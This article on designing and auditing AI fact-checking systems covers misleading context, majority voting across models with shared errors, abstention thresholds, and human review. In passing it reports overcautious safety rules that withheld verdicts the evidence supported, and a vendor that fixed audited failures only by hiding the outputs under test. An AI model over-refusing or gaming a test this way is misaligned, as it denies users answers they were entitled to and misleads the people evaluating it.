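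The best recent result for prompting a model to reconsider its answer comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*. They chose questions that open models reliably answered correctly, then added misleading text, such as other models agreeing on a wrong answer. This text reduced accuracy to 71% on the 250 facts where Qwen3 30B's knowledge was least secure. Asking the model to reconsider raised it to 84%. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable and lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on a similar set.

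In this test the model's memory was always right and the added text always supported the wrong answer, so returning to memory always helped. A fact-checker also encounters claims where its memory is out of date and the new document is correct. The developer should measure *b* and *f* on both kinds of claim.

Neutral wording may also help with the first question. The UK's AI Security Institute found that telling a model to rephrase the user's input as a question made it less likely to agree with the user, and worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. The study used topics without a clear factual answer, so the effect on verdicts is uncertain.

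### Separating the evidence from the verdict

A developer can also split the judgement into two steps. The first model call lists the passages that support or contradict the claim and gives no verdict. The second call receives only the claim and the list. If the list is empty, ordinary software can stop the process and return "not enough evidence".

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) shows why that stop is useful. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, checked 697 claims from news stories it had written itself, many of them with deliberate errors. For 114 of the claims, a Google search returned nothing, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74. It was right on 64 of these, but 76% of all the claims were false, so guessing "false" would have worked well too. A model that guessed this way would also reject a true local story that nobody had put online.

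With search on, GPT-4o gave 92 wrong verdicts. Yao and colleagues traced 55 to irrelevant search results, 10 to missing results and 27 to faulty reasoning. A separate step that rejects pages that don't address the claim could catch many of the 65 search failures. Yao and colleagues didn't test such a step, and some of those claims might still have ended in a wrong verdict.

The new step can introduce its own errors. If the summary of the Snopes article on the Connery letter leaves out the sentence that calls the letter a joke, the second call cannot recover that information. The developer should pass along the quoted passages, with their publishers and dates, as well as the summary.

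In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield suggests that a user who sees many citations to Reddit should ask for news coverage or expert analysis. A fact-checking system could make the same request automatically before giving a verdict, whenever none of its sources is reliable.

### Why a vote removes fewer errors than expected

Asking several models and taking the majority verdict works well if the models make different mistakes, but models trained on much the same web text tend to learn the same myths.

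Suppose several models each judge 1,000 claims with 80% accuracy, so each makes 200 errors. In one case, every model's errors fall at random. In the other, all the models have learned the same 100 errors, and each model's other 100 fall at random among the remaining 900 claims.

| Models voting | Wrong verdicts, all errors independent | Wrong verdicts, 100 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
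| 3 | 104 | 131 |
| 9 | 20 | 101 |

For three models, the independent figure comes from adding the chance that exactly two are wrong to the chance that all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

In the second case, all the models make the same 100 errors, so voting cannot correct them. Each model is also wrong on one in nine of the other 900 claims, and a majority of three is wrong on about 31 of them. Adding more models can remove those 31 errors.

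The correlation between any two models' errors in the second case is 0.44, which is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a checker does with a claim and a document. The earlier formula for repeated answers from one chatbot also works for votes:

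effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

On the main dataset, the nine-model vote was 72.0% accurate, while the best single model reached 71.8%. If the models had voted independently, the vote would have been about 94% accurate. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Identifying the best model requires a test with reference labels, which a developer who has audited the checker already has.

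A larger vote did no better in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Fifteen models voting answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that a model had given.

More accurate models still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong options more often, even when the models came from different companies. A model used to grade another also accepts errors that it shares. In the same study, graders overestimated the accuracy of models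 weaker than themselves.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, models with independent errors would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%.

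Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The most encouraging result is that groups of models chosen by measured diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The reduction was only about 0.2 wrong answers per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on a very hard exam. Diversity helped there mostly by preventing a majority from forming, and the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and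 left 5.5 more questions unanswered per 100.

Asking one model the same question several times and taking the majority answer is an even weaker form of voting. In a test by Yao and colleagues, the majority of five answers from GPT-4o without search was wrong 42 times, compared with 33 for a single run at the least random setting.

In a debate, models also read each other's answers before they settle on a verdict. This could help if one model has noticed a passage that the others missed, but it spreads mistakes too. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3 30B on 995 questions that it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context, such as other models agreeing on a wrong answer, cut its accuracy to 33.8%. In a related test, one correct answer among the wrong ones made the model noticeably more accurate. A developer who uses debate should therefore record each model's verdict before it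 sees the others, and investigate when one model disagrees with the rest.

### Checking a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no reference labels. The checker judges a claim and its exact opposite separately. For example, a model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" must be wrong about one of them. Two models that each accept both statements share an error.

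In one comparison, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and checking for contradictions could alone prove that at least 11% were. This check can't catch a model that accepts the false statement in a pair and rejects the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. A low number of contradictions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The two statements also have to be exact opposites, such as "Connery wrote the letter" and "Connery did not write the letter". "Connery wrote the letter" and "Jobs wrote the letter" wouldn't work, because both could be false.

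### Training for stable answers

Xu and colleagues tried to fix instability in the model itself. They suspected that a model holds on to a fact more firmly if it also knows related facts, and measured this with a score they call neighbour-consistency belief:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and the other terms are the same rate for each of *m* related questions. For example, the main question might be which Brazilian became a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union (Marcelo Viana), with related questions about the rest of his career. A model that always answers the main question correctly, but answers two related ones correctly 90% and 40% of the time, scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

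The score did predict stability. The main comparison used only facts that the model answered correctly every time without interference. When simulated peers gave Qwen3 30B misleading input, its accuracy fell by 18% on the highest-scoring facts and 29% on the lowest-scoring ones. Getting the same answer to a repeated question is therefore not enough to show that a model will keep its verdict after reading a bad source.

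The training method uses a teacher and a student copy of the model, as Schuster and colleagues did to counter repetition. In this version, the student reads related or irrelevant text and learns to match the teacher's answer. Xu and colleagues used it to teach 100 facts to Qwen2.5 32B, which had previously got them wrong. The model's accuracy under misleading pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods.

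This is a large gain, but it comes from one model and 100 facts that don't change over time. The method rewards a model for keeping its answer whatever text it reads, which could also make it resist corrections. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to reinforce false information against correct evidence. A developer should measure how often the trained model corrects a wrong belief as well as how often it keeps a right one, as in the tests by Sun and colleagues. For claims about current events, correcting wrong beliefs probably matters more.

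### Fewer refusals, more right and wrong answers

In August 2024, leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false news claims and repeated the falsehood in response to another 18%. A year later, they declined none and repeated the falsehood 35% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard attributes the change to chatbots now searching the web and treating unreliable pages as credible.

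The same figures imply that accurate debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. If the false share had stayed at 26% for the kind of question they already answered, about 55% of their answers to the questions they used to decline would have been false. This calculation assumes that the two audits were equally difficult.

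The drop in refusals may not explain the rise in falsehoods. The August 2025 audit used only ten false claims, in the same three prompt styles as NewsGuard's Pravda audit, according to Euronews (2025). NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time and declined to answer 5% of the time. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown far fewer refusals but hardly any more falsehoods.

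The chatbots also differed widely in how often they spread falsehoods. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reproduces NewsGuard's August 2025 scores, which range from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and Perplexity at 47%. None of the chatbots declined to answer, so Claude and Gemini achieved their lower rates without refusing. In NewsGuard's August 2026 audit of pro-China claims, Western chatbots still almost never declined, and 24% of their responses failed to debunk the claim.

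Yao and colleagues offer a more controlled comparison, because they gave GPT-4o the same 697 claims with and without search.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% |
| Accuracy when it gave a verdict | 91% | 84% |
| True claims called false | 2% | 15% |

The first row includes the few correct verdicts that came with wrong reasons. Search made GPT-4o more useful overall but made its individual verdicts less dependable. Correct verdicts on false claims rose from 39% to 72%, but on true claims they fell from 87% to 68%.

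### Choosing when to withhold a verdict

Suppose a checker judges 1,000 claims with 80% accuracy and so gets 200 wrong. If it judges only the 700 claims for which its confidence is highest, and gets 92% of those right, it gets 56 wrong.

| | Answer all 1,000 | Answer the surest 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 644 |
| Wrong | 200 | 56 |
| No verdict | 0 | 300 |

By withholding a verdict on 300 claims, the checker avoids 144 errors but loses 156 correct verdicts. It would have been right on only 52% of those claims, little better than a coin toss.

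Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. If a right verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and no verdict is worth 0, the checker should answer only when its probability of being right is above:

c / (1 + c)

If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. A newsroom that publishes verdicts under its own name will probably want a high threshold, while a tool that suggests leads to a reporter can use a lower one.

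This works only if the checker's confidence is well calibrated, and a model's stated confidence can be misleading. Saadat and Nemzer asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100, then added that number to the score for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 69.0. But any model with the same 84.5% accuracy would get that score by reporting a confidence of 100 every time, so the result doesn't show that Gemini could identify its own errors.

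A developer can also withhold the verdict if no retrieved page addresses the claim, if reliable sources conflict, or if supporting and refuting queries lead to different verdicts. The developer should keep each rule only if testing shows that it helps, because safety rules caused the system by Pavlíček and colleagues to withhold many verdicts that the evidence supported.

### When abstention is biased

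Withholding verdicts can reduce the total number of errors but still serve one group badly. Suppose half of the 1,000 claims in the example are in English and half are in Serbian, and the checker is less confident on the Serbian claims.

| | English | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 500 |
| Right verdicts | 414 | 230 |
| Wrong verdicts | 36 | 20 |
| No verdict | 50 | 250 |
| Accuracy when it gives a verdict | 92% | 92% |

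The checker gives no verdict on half of Serbian claims, compared with a tenth of English ones. Its verdicts are equally accurate in both languages, so Serbian speakers see fewer wrong ones. But if nobody else is checking Serbian claims, false ones will circulate for longer.

GPT-4o showed a similar imbalance between topics. Without search, it failed to assess a claim correctly, or gave the wrong reasons, for 80% of claims from local news stories and 39% from national or international ones. Most of these failures were non-answers. It also gave no verdict on 56% of false claims but only 11% of true ones, a difference that search nearly removed.

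Combined figures can hide this kind of imbalance. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but these rates count both false claims and non-responses, so they don't show how often users were misled.

A developer who finds that a model withholds verdicts more often for one group can lower the confidence threshold for that group, but this will also give the group more wrong verdicts. Better evidence in the group's language, or a reviewer who reads it, provides more answers without adding those errors.

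### How readers respond to wrong or uncertain verdicts

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people saw ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did.

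People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. The study used a model that is now several generations old, but errors had a similar effect in a 2026 experiment by He, Horne and Nevo, whose bots ran on GPT-5.1. There, wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it.

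The result for unsure answers matters for abstention because readers may not treat "no verdict" as neutral. A checker that outputs only "I can't verify this" doesn't explain why. A message such as "The only source we found is a site with a record of false stories, and no other outlet has reported this" gives readers a reason for caution. Developers should test such messages on readers with both true and false claims, since a warning could also make people doubt accurate news.

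### Which claims to send to a person

People are less likely than models to make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry as much information as four to six independent ones. A human reviewer can therefore catch errors that another model would probably repeat.

Disagreement between models is useful for choosing which claims to send to a person. In Kohli's main test, the nine models' combined verdict was right on 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed and 63.1% of the rest. But a person reviewing every disagreement would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items, and 29 unanimous verdicts would still have been wrong. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, so models would probably disagree less often on a normal workload.

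Reviewers should first see claims that could cause serious harm if the checker misjudged them, such as medical advice, voting instructions or an accusation against a named person. These need review even when the checker is confident. Reviewers should then see claims on which the available evidence is poor or contradictory, especially in breaking news and local stories. Yao and colleagues also recommend human involvement for local news and recent events.

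Reviewers should also check a random sample of the verdicts that the checker is sure of. If they look only at doubtful cases, they will miss the myths that all the models share. If they check 50 of the 700 answered claims each week and the error rate is 8%, they will find about four mistakes a week, and after 12 weeks they will know the error rate to within roughly two percentage points. Drawing the sample equally from each language or political side also shows whether errors are more common for one than for another.

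Gorbett and colleagues trained software to detect shared errors among claims that two models had both accepted. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets, this fell to about 65%. Such software can help order the queue but can't replace the random sample.

### What the reviewer should see

The reviewer needs to see the original claim, its date and language, and any rewritten version the system produced. The screen should also show the passages for and against the claim, with enough surrounding text to make their context clear, and each publisher's name and record. If several pages copied one report, they should appear as one source.

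Reviewers also need to check the links. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. A reviewer who sees only a summary with links could approve a claim that none of the linked pages contains.

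The system should hide its verdict until the reviewer has entered one, because a fluent explanation can sway the reader. If the two verdicts differ, the reviewer can read the model's reasons and change the verdict, and the system should save both versions. A second person should independently review a sample of cases, including some in which the first reviewer agreed with the model.

### How often to repeat the audit

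A single audit quickly goes out of date. In NewsGuard's monthly tests, the share of responses that either repeated a false claim or declined to answer was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. The claims changed each month, so these figures reflect changes in the difficulty of the claims as well as changes in the chatbots.

A developer can separate changes in the checker from changes in the difficulty of the claims by testing it on a fixed set of claims alongside a new set. If the checker gets worse on both, it has probably changed. If it gets worse only on the new set, those claims may be harder. A short test each month and a full audit every few months would be a reasonable schedule for a busy system. The short test should also run after any change to the model, prompt, search engine or source ratings.

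Testing on the new claims also helps detect repairs that work only on the original test. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Repeating those queries would show that the errors had disappeared, but not whether Bing now handles similar questions any better.
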